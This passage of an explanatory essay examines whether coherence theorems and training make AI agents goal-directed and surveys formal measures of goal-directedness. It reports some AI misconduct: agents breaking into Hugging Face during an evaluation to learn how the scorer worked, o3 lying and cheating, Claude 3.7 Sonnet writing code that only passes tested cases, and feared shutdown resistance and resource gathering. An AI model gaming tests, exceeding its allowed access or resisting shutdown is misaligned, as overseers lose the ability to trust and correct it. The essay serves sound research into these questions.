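We would also expect the lost coins if the agent had a preferential gap, since improving the long game by even 99 coins doesn't make the agent prefer it. But an agent with a complete ranking could behave the same way. If it cared only about the share of available coins it collected, it would be indifferent between a short game and a long one in which it took every coin, and it might also choose between them at random. We could distinguish the two kinds of agent by offering a short game with all its coins or a long game with only half of them. The agent that cares about shares would take the short game, while an agent with preferences only between games of equal length would still have no preference. We can't tell from Neutrality and Usefulness scores alone which kind of agent the training produced.

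Even on the cautious reading, developers can train agents that don't treat a longer run as better just because it contains more reward. Whether the agents would stay that way is a separate question. Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that an agent able to rewrite its preferences before a long series of trades would have a reason to make them complete. Petersen's results imply that it could do just as well with incomplete preferences by remembering what it had turned down.

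## Whether training makes AI agents care about outcomes

Thornley's agents choose at random between short and long games because researchers picked a reward to make them do so, not because any theorem about preferences requires it. Similarly, saying that advanced AI will maximise utility doesn't show that it will be dangerous, because every policy maximises some utility function, including the policy of Shah's twitching robot. Shah agrees that nobody would build that robot, but we need to know about developers and training to say what people will build instead.

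### Two premises

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented on Shah's 2018 post that it had missed how the original argument works. Another participant replied that the argument has two premises:

- The agent cares chiefly about outcomes, meaning how the future turns out as a result of what it does.
- A highly competent agent that cares about outcomes behaves in the ways people fear. For example, it gathers resources and resists being shut down, because this helps it bring about almost any outcome.

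The second premise alone gives no reason to expect danger. Suppose an agent's only desire is to act at random and never plan ahead. It could satisfy this desire perfectly, and becoming more competent wouldn't lead it to gather resources.

Coherence arguments bear on the second premise. They give an agent that wants something from the future a reason not to throw away money that could buy more of it, but they don't imply that an agent wants anything from the future. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah points out that Omohundro built the first premise into his definition of artificial intelligence, which covers only systems that have goals and try to accomplish them by acting in the world. We then have to ask whether a given program meets that definition.

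Shah later suggested testing whether the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could replace the first premise by considering an AI system that can perfectly predict a world without chance. If advanced AI is dangerous, this system should be dangerous too. But in such a world the theorem requires only that the system's preferences be transitive, and nobody would conclude from that alone that the system will take over the world.

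### Grading by results

In his comment, Yudkowsky defends the first premise by appealing to training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward, and training makes the more highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Yudkowsky argues that if the reward depends on later outcomes, strategies that keep returning to where they started will receive less reward, and training will remove them. He thinks natural selection did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

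Suppose an agent starts with a cherry and ten pence, and can swap one fruit for another for a penny. Its reward is the number of pence it holds at the end, plus a fixed amount for whichever fruit it has. If it trades the cherry for a banana, the banana for an apple, and the apple for a cherry, it ends with a cherry and seven pence, three pence fewer than if it had made no trades. Training on this reward will therefore discourage this cycle of trades. Shah's function, which rewards an agent for each step of whatever it was going to do anyway, would have encouraged the cycle, but no developer has a reason to train on that function.

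Yudkowsky's case combines claims that need different kinds of support.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Under this reward, circling earns less than staying put | Arithmetic |
| Developers will go on rewarding distant outcomes | Evidence about what developers want and what sells |
| Systems trained this way will care about outcomes, even in unfamiliar situations | Experiments on trained systems |

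Developers already use rewards of this kind when they train language models on tasks with checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests. The participant who separated the two premises accepted Yudkowsky's argument as a good way to defend the first. He also strongly expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, but he objected that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume this without arguing for it, and that no theorem guarantees it. Others replied that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. If so, some coherence arguments are partly forecasts about how companies will train AI, and we should judge them as forecasts.

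The third claim in the table is the hardest to establish. An agent could stop circling because it cares about its pence, or because it has learned never to take back a fruit it has given up. Both kinds of agent finish the training game with ten pence. To tell them apart, we could let each swap a cherry for a banana, then offer it the cherry back with a bonus of five pence. The first would accept if it valued the bonus more than having the banana instead of the cherry, and the second would refuse.

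Yudkowsky cites a practical example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He says agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to carry out the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026, after a brief independent investigation, that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is good evidence that agents trained by current methods can pursue a result through many steps their developers never asked for. It is weaker evidence about what else they care about, or whether they would pursue results as hard in other settings.

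### The demand for planners

Developers may also want systems that care about outcomes. One critic of Shah argued that people will need AI to make long-term plans, if only to defend themselves against other people's dangerous AI, and that the ability to make such plans is almost goal-directed by definition. Shah answered that Google Maps plans routes well without trying to acquire anything. The critic replied that Google Maps works only within the map it was given, and that a system that built its own model of the world would learn that money and computing power help with most plans. She also thought that someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine, so it makes little difference whether a machine or a person carries out the plan.

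As the critic says, a wider model of the world makes more plans available. But whether the system is dangerous depends on which actions it may include in a plan and how it scores them, and developers have some control over both. A route planner with a much better map would remain harmless if it still compared only roads.

Shah has since moved somewhat towards the first premise. He wrote in a later discussion that he now thought reinforcement learning with large neural networks was more likely to produce very general AI than he had believed in 2018, and that this made goal-directed systems more likely. He still thought it unclear whether such training would produce them.

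### From weak goals to strong goals

In the AI Impacts reply to Shah, Katja Grace argues that coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without logically implying it. Any behaviour is possible for a coherent agent, but some behaviour may be much more common among agents under pressure to be coherent. She says this pressure could come from an agent reforming its own preferences, its makers selecting for coherence, or coherent agents outcompeting others.

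She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple enjoy sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Likewise, an agent that twitches because its urges conflict may change, while one that wants to twitch has no reason to.

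In another example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership at $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $1 a week more than for the basic membership and can't attend the morning classes. If the program cares about the owner's money and fitness but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. We could also explain its choices by saying that it likes agreeing to things.

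Grace expects an agent that repairs its preferences to keep them close to what they were. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste fewer balls and pursue them more effectively. This is a plausible guess, but it doesn't follow from the axioms, which also permit the agent to develop an unrelated new desire.

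In the discussion of the AI Impacts essay, Grace distinguished weakly having goals, where outcomes sometimes influence what an agent does, from strongly having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She and Shah agreed that coherence arguments describe a way to get from weak goals to strong ones, but Shah doubted the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. For example, he thought that even a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to questions, might not care about anything. In her summary of the debate for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace wrote that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness but that the two seem likely to increase together. Shah said the summary looked good to him.

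They also agreed that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It probably doesn't affect a system with no goals. It may become substantial as soon as a system has weak goals, or only when the system is already close to pursuing outcomes consistently. Grace notes in her essay that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. But she adds that computers have sometimes quickly done things that took humans that long to develop, and that inconsistency may have helped social animals that benefit from hypocrisy.

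Richard Ngo objected that we don't know what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser. He compared utility to the health points that characters in computer games lose when they are hurt. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they are hurt enough, but we still wouldn't know what a person's health points are. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a proof that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that they might help with that decision, but said that someone designing an artificial liver would need to understand cells and tissues instead. His objection matters most for claims about how to build or repair an AI system. Even if it isn't settled, we can test a forecast that systems will waste less as developers improve them, if we define waste.

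### Reasons to reform

The first of Grace's three routes assumes that an incoherent agent would want to become coherent, which she questions in another essay. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1, leaving it a dollar poorer. The agent considered each trade fair, so by its own valuations it ended up in as good a position as it started in, even though we want to say it made a mistake.

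The incoherence spreads to other goods. If the agent thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then the loaf is worth two apples at one of its prices for apples and one apple at the other. Grace compares this to a contradiction in logic, from which anything follows. An agent that can value anything at any amount can equally conclude that it should become more coherent or less coherent. She isn't sure the incoherence always spreads this far, since an agent might be incoherent only about apples. She also observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that they tend to become more coherent over time. She asks for an explanation, preferably one that also applies to AI.

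The agent may also prefer more money to less, which would give it a reason to change something after losing the dollar. But it could drop that preference and keep both valuations of the apple, and the axioms don't determine which it should give up. People may settle such conflicts by trusting the judgement they feel surest about, and an AI system might do the same if its designers or training gave it a similar sense of confidence.

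Developers don't have this difficulty, because they know they would rather keep the dollar. Grace gives the example of an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and has an AI system that pays $15 for one on Tuesdays. The system may be coherent, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but the owner will still want to correct it. Pressure from developers is therefore more reliable than an agent's urge to reform itself, but it pushes the system towards whatever the developers want. They may want it to follow rules, such as keeping to a budget or never deceiving a customer, whether or not it cares about outcomes.

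### A stock market in a classroom

Competition is supposed to favour maximisers even if nobody, including the agents and their makers, tries to produce maximisers. The participant who set out the two premises offered a counterexample in which a class of teenagers trades shares with pretend money. The teenagers want the prices on the board to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 and 666, and none of them cares about finishing with the most money. Easy, risk-free profits are therefore available, but nobody takes them.

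The reply was that such pupils soon run out of money. Suppose a share pays $50 at the end of each round, and a pupil with $1,000 buys 14 of them at $69 to keep that price on the board. She spends $966, gets $700 back and starts the next round with $734. If even a few pupils want money, they will sell to her until she can no longer affect the price. Trading then follows the choices of pupils who care about money, even though the others still find the same numbers funny.

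This is correct for a market in which losses carry over and some traders care about money. It fails if the teacher gives everyone a fresh $1,000 each round, or if the lesson ends early. It also shows only that the market will become coherent, since the pupils who lost their money haven't changed their preferences. To apply it to AI, we have to identify what corresponds to the money. A company may keep paying for an assistant that earns less than a ruthless one would, if customers find it pleasant and regulators trust it. The participant who described the classroom replied that the rejoinder assumes the disputed point, that AI systems will care almost entirely about outcomes.

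Some people expect a similar competition inside a single mind. In the discussion of *Is strong coherence anti natural*, one reply describes a mind in which some parts happen to cooperate to bring about a consequence, while others get in each other's way. We would expect the cooperating parts to have more effect on the world, just as a car covers more distance when its two drivers want to go to the same place. But this doesn't automatically give them more control over the mind. In a neural network, training strengthens whatever raised the reward, so cooperating parts will gain control only if what they bring about is rewarded.

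### What agents learn from a reward

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that evolution is evidence against the idea that selection by results produces an agent with a single fixed goal. Natural selection favoured animals that left more surviving descendants. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals do this, but mammals came to value them for their own sake.

The example is good evidence that an agent needn't care about the result it was selected for, but weaker evidence that it won't care about outcomes at all. Animals and people do care about some outcomes. For example, a frightened animal wants to be somewhere safe, and a friend wants the other person to do well. Play is a better example of activity that isn't about outcomes, since much of its value lies in the activity itself. People also seem to have many projects that don't contribute to any overall goal, and they usually accept moderate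 success in several instead of the most they could get in one. Obsession and addiction are closer to maximising a single thing, but neither is the normal human condition.

Evidence from AI systems is harder to interpret because developers reward several things at once. They can use the same kind of feedback to reward a model for correct answers and penalise it for flagrant lying. When they train on users' ratings, they reward approval. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes guesses that the average user likes a good deal of flattery. If so, the ratings reward flattery, and a flattering model could have learned either a flattering style or to seek high ratings. Only a model that seeks high ratings would stop flattering a user who plainly disliked flattery.

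In the same discussion, Byrnes considers why o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, sometimes lied and cheated. One possibility is that it got some questions right by cheating during training and was rewarded for it. Another is that cheating could not succeed in OpenAI's training, but the training pushed the model towards what Byrnes calls "ruthless consequentialism", which led it to cheat once people were using it. He presents this as a hypothesis, and says we don't know whether o3 was ever rewarded for cheating.

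The second explanation would support the first premise much better than the first, because it says that the model learned to care about a result and finds new ways to reach it. The two explanations also lead to different predictions. A model that picked up cheating as a habit should mostly use tricks like those that earned rewards in training, and may use them even where they don't help. A model that cares about the result should invent new tricks when they are useful and drop them when honest work is easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from 2025, had a similar fault. It sometimes wrote code that handled only the cases the tests would check, which Anthropic attributed to rewards the model had received in training. That supports the habit explanation in one case, though the same rewards could also have taught the model to care about passing tests.

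A system may even gather resources without caring about anything we would recognise as an outcome in the world. One participant in the debate over Shah's post observed that chess programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to get more computing power. Another described how a chess program might come to do so. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, and this takes memory. If the programmers forget to set a limit, the search may fill the computer's memory. The operating system then closes a program to free up space, and it may close one other than AlphaZero. With more memory for its search, AlphaZero plays better and wins more often. If training rewards wins, it will strengthen the habit of searching widely at the start of a game.

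This scenario is hypothetical, and its author accepted that AlphaZero's network might not detect the benefit. A programmer could also prevent it by capping the memory. But if it happened, the program would close competing programs without knowing they existed. The behaviour people fear could therefore arise even if the first premise were false, and a developer who checked only whether the program cared about the world outside the game would miss this possibility.

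### Caring about more than outcomes

The first premise is that the agent cares *chiefly* about outcomes. It starts to fail when the agent's preferences about its own immediate actions outweigh its preferences about what follows from them. Several people on both sides of the debate expect advanced AI to have both kinds of preference. The second premise allows the agent to care about several future times, or a whole stretch of the future, rather than one final moment.

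Suppose an AI system trades shares for a company and cares about profit, but won't lie for any gain. A rival can exploit it by asking a question whose honest answer loses it money. The system is still coherent, because it prefers losing the money to lying. It still looks for the most profitable honest strategy, so we can often predict its trades by treating it as a maximiser. We can also expect it to want more capital. But whether it would resist being shut down depends on whether it cares about obeying a shutdown instruction as much as it cares about honesty. To find out, we would have to look at how the company trained it and how it behaves when obeying would reduce its profit.

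## Utility functions as short descriptions of behaviour

One answer to the charge of emptiness is that a utility function has content when it predicts a system's behaviour more accurately, or more briefly, than a plain account of what the system does. We can predict trades the share-trading system hasn't made yet if we treat it as a maximiser of honest profit. Treating the twitching robot as a maximiser of twitches adds nothing to what we could learn by watching it.

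The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act as such an agent would. Dennett argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

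*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A program that plays games well is easier to describe by its goal. For example, part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, far longer than "it wants to win at Go".

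### Chess moves and twitches

Suppose a chess program has 32 legal moves in every position. Recording which one it plays takes 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32. An observer who assumes that the program is trying to win can narrow the choice to 4 good moves, and then needs only 2 bits to record which one it plays. This saves 3 bits a move, or 120 bits over a game of 40 moves. The observer also has to state the rules of chess, the goal and a method for finding good moves. If that takes 12,000 bits, the description that uses the goal becomes the shorter one after 100 games.

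Now suppose the robot twitches left or right in no particular pattern. A record of 1,000 twitches takes 1,000 bits. A description using a utility function that assigns 1 to each of these twitches must contain the same list, plus an instruction to maximise the function, so it is never shorter than the record, however long the observer watches. If the robot always twitches the same way, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than a description that uses a utility function.

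The 2019 reply that called Shah's reasoning technically sound makes this argument. Assuming a goal can shorten the description of a system's behaviour or reduce the work needed to predict it. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is quicker to ask which move would win. How much work this saves depends on the observer. The length of a description depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

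Shah answered that this standard is too easy to meet. For many people without technical training, the best model they have of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. He said a goal might be our best model of a system either because we know so little that even a poor model is the best we have, or because the goal accurately predicts what the system does in new situations. We learn much about the system only in the second case. Another participant objected that the test is often unnecessary. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a proposed AI system, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and then we could check directly whether it deceives people.

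Shah's distinction suggests that we should measure both how well a goal predicts behaviour and whether it beats the alternatives we considered. The objection about unnecessary work is weaker for a system that already exists, because we can fit a goal to some of its behaviour and use that goal to predict the rest.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's contrast into a calculation. An observer watches a system's trajectory, or history. The observer has two families of explanations. A device is a rule that goes directly from inputs to actions, while an agent picks actions that serve a goal. If the observer starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to be either, Bayes' rule gives

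P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent explanations assign to the system's actions, averaged over all the goals on the observer's list, and M_d is the corresponding average over devices.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. With six things it might face and four directions, it has 24 possible contexts. The observer learns the device's rule from experience. If the system has been in a context N times and moved left n of those times, the observer assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 4) to its moving left the next time it is in that context. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon of the four. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the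 observer averages over all values of ε.

Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family assigned to the trajectory. A lower score means a better prediction.

| Trajectory | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
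| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's behaviour, because that balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules.

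For the random trajectory, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but both explanations are poor. Choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score better than either, at 100 × ln 4 = 138.6. This resembles Shah's laptop example. The calculation compares only the families the observer supplies, so it must rank one of them highest even if they all fit poorly.

The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. In another trajectory, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns round and goes to the green one. Devices score 64.5 and agents that keep one goal throughout score 92.1, so the triangle looks like a device. When Orseau and colleagues let agents occasionally switch goals, the agents' score falls to 30.3 and the triangle looks like an agent. Similarly, the verdict on the wall-follower might have been different if the list of goals had included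 staying close to walls.

A longer list of goals isn't always better. McGregor and colleagues note that their theorem, which supplies a goal and an imagined environment to fit any deterministic policy, is a challenge for this approach. If the list contained a tailor-made goal for every device, with the same weight as that device, the two families would predict equally well and no trajectory could distinguish between them.

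Orseau and colleagues suggest giving longer descriptions less weight, halving it for each extra bit. Tailor-made goals then get very little weight. But a device can contain a planner, so you can turn any description of an agent by its goal into a description of a device by adding a general-purpose planning program. This adds a fixed number of bits, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the trajectory is. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider counting running time as well as length, which penalises devices that have to do a lot of planning. They point out that this can make everything look like an agent if agents' planning time isn't counted, and propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. The observer chooses the size of that penalty.

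### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

To calculate it, we have to know what behaviour a utility function predicts. Assuming perfect maximisation would rule out any agent that makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every average utility an agent could achieve, and for each one take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is only one decision, these policies have the form

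π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s)),

where EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s and the sum covers all the available actions. The number β measures how closely the agent follows the utility function. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a series of decisions, the formula replaces EU with a value that takes into account that the agent's later choices will be equally noisy.

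The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)],

where the sum runs over the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The formula matches the mouse's behaviour when β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

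MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, that acting at random scores 0, and that nothing can score above 0 for a utility function it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. They accept this because such a mouse clearly isn't missing the cheese by accident, though they mention giving it a negative score as an alternative.

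If utility may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the robot's position. For example, a robot that can move in four directions might go clockwise round a loop of four squares. A utility function that rewards those squares predicts that the robot will stay on the loop, but not in which direction it will go. Two of the four moves keep it on the loop, so the score is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 per step, half the maximum. Making one square more valuable doesn't help, because the function then predicts that the robot will enter that square from either side.

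They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it upwards. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping on the cliff and loses 1 for every other square. They calculated one score using this reward. For another, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function over positions that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

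| Policy | Score with the known reward | Score with the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Acts at random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Acts at random 50% of the time | 0.2 | 2.9 |

As the goal gets larger, the score for the known reward mostly falls, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well on an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The second score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the reward it was built to maximise. So the best description of a policy can be narrower than the goal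 its designer gave it. (With a one-square goal, the best function found does worse than the known reward, which shows that the search can miss good candidates.)

Even a little random behaviour cuts the score for the known reward from 37.8 to 2.4, probably because the formula assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, while these policies make both equally often, even next to the cliff. The score therefore tests a theory of how agents make mistakes as well as a theory of what they want.

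A low score is only weak evidence that a system has no goal, since it may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places. They make the search for goals easier by proving that if a policy affects a distant target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. An agent with a goal for next week should therefore also score as goal-directed toward the state of the world tomorrow.

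Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation for large systems. For a language model, the choice of variables also matters. We would learn little from scoring it on the text it outputs, since that text consists of its own actions.

### Policies that rewards tend to produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a single utility function. They ask whether a policy looks more like one that somebody obtained by optimising a random reward or one that somebody picked at random. Their score is

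G(π) = P(π | optimised for a random reward) / P(π | picked at random).

If both origins are equally likely beforehand, G equals p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from optimisation. They train a classifier to estimate p. In another version, they compare policies optimised for sparse rewards, which are near zero almost everywhere, with policies optimised for ordinary random rewards. An agent seeking a sparse reward often has to plan many steps ahead.

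They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the agent can always choose to stay where it is. They found optimal policies for half of them and picked random policies for the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put. The policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. A robot that twitches in the corner is optimal for Shah's function, but it would presumably get a low score because few random rewards would make that behaviour optimal.

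They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, using either every token (a word or part of a word) of each text as a training signal or only one random token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell the copies apart, and largely still could when the models had been trained on another set of problems. It placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The result shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but it is much weaker evidence about goals, because learning from one token in a text is only loosely like seeking a distant reward, and the classifier may have detected some other effect of the training.

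### Telling goals from mistakes

Each of these methods assumes something about how a system gets from its goal to its actions. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system usually takes a best action and otherwise errs at random, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that it makes worse mistakes less often. People's mistakes are more systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether we could learn both the goal and the mistakes from behaviour without such assumptions.

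We can describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. Suppose Mia, a beginner at chess, leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. We would say that she wants to win and didn't notice the threat, but other pairs fit all her moves just as well.

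| Planner | Reward | The lost queen |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for good moves but misses some threats | Winning | A mistake |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever move she makes, 0 for any other | Exactly what she wanted |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever move she makes, 0 for any other | What she least wanted |
| Plays her moves whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Of no interest to her |
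| Treats losing as winning, then plans as in the first row | Losing | A stroke of luck |

The reward in the second row is Shah's function again. The third row reverses both the reward and the planner, so the reversals cancel out. In the fourth row, the planner specifies all of Mia's behaviour, so the reward adds nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair doesn't rule out the contrived ones, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits Mia gives her policy, so a program that produces the pair needs only a short addition to produce the policy. Given the policy, another short addition produces any of the pairs in the middle three rows. These three are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits. The last row is the first with two signs reversed, so it is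 almost exactly as long as the first.

Their argument assumes a programming language in which these additions are short, which is reasonable for ordinary languages. Simplicity still fails as a criterion if running time is counted, because the planner in the fourth row takes no longer than the policy it contains. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours a reward of 0, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the second and third rows.

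Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. This is plausible but unproven. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, and the size can vary between goods. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased, as with the Allais gambles. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that an assistant that wanted to help Mia couldn't tell from simplicity whether to help her win or lose.

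Identifying rewards also raises milder problems. As with utilities, we cannot infer the scale of rewards from behaviour, but this is harmless. Different rewards may also lead to the same behaviour in one environment, but if we know that the agent is optimal, we can tell them apart by watching it in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, however, remains even when we know what the person would do in every situation.

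Describing a chess program by its goal still makes the description shorter. If the shortest program that reproduces its moves works by searching for a win, the planner in the fourth row can contain that search. The description is still short and still includes winning, but as part of the planner rather than as the reward. This difference doesn't affect predictions, since all the pairs give the same moves, but it matters to someone who wants to give Mia what she wants or to say which of her moves were mistakes.

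Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. The assumptions are normative because they specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One option is to assume that people are rational apart from random errors, but this is too strong, because a systematic bias will then look like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann think starting from this assumption and adjusting the planner to fit the behaviour is more promising.

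Another source of evidence is what happens inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one of his possible hands can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice is a program, we can look at the code to see which is right. A program that wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while one that wants to please Bob estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

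We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her play would still require normative assumptions. The code needs interpretation too, because a variable called "chance of winning" might not represent that. The internal numbers of a neural network don't even have labels. MacDermott and colleagues hope to look for utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states, but such a function might predict the network's decisions well without showing what those states represent.

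## Theorems that assume more than consistency

We could infer what Alice wanted from her call at poker only after assuming something about how she chooses. Theorems about AI agents also need extra assumptions, because consistency alone permits any policy if we can choose the utility function freely. Some theorems assume that the agent cares only about final outcomes, that its goals are as likely to favour one outcome as another, or that it succeeds at a wide range of tasks. With such an assumption, they reach conclusions that could be false of a real agent.

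### Early choices and later ones

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, consider an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. There is no randomness, and the agent cares only about its final state.

Suppose a robot has two steps. On the first it enters one of two rooms, and on the second it takes a fruit. The left room has an apple and a banana, and the right room has a banana and a cherry. The robot would take the apple in the left room and the banana in the right. If these choices are optimal, an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana is at least as good as a cherry. The value of each room is the value of the best fruit in it:

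V(left) = max(u(apple), u(banana)) = u(apple)

V(right) = max(u(banana), u(cherry)) = u(banana)

If the robot then enters the right room, it ends up with a banana when it could have had an apple. Its policy is optimal only if the two fruits have equal utility. A cherry could still be worse. But suppose that on other days the robot starts in a hall and chooses a cupboard that contains only a cherry over the right room. Then a cherry must be at least as good as a banana, so all three fruits are equally good and the robot has no preference among them.

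Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy is optimal only under complete indifference between the final states exactly when conflicts like these link them all. Their example is an agent that could go anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. Staying is always optimal only if each state is at least as good as every other, which makes them all equally good. Shah's twitching robot is such an agent if it twitches wherever we put it down and we count only its final position.

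*Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces the idea with a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. If the program has stored 5 and 8 and then stores 12 as the next number, its stored answers conflict, whether or not anyone exploits the mistake. Wentworth and Lorell emphasise that their theorem likewise needs no money pump or hostile trader.

The result needs the assumption that only the final state matters. If the robot gets a large enough reward for entering the right room, its policy is optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, but reply that coherence is about maximising utility over something specific. They compare goals to electric charges. We can create any electric field by placing charges wherever we like, but the field in the empty space between charges must obey much stricter laws. In the same way, an agent's choices are constrained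 when they are far from whatever it cares about directly.

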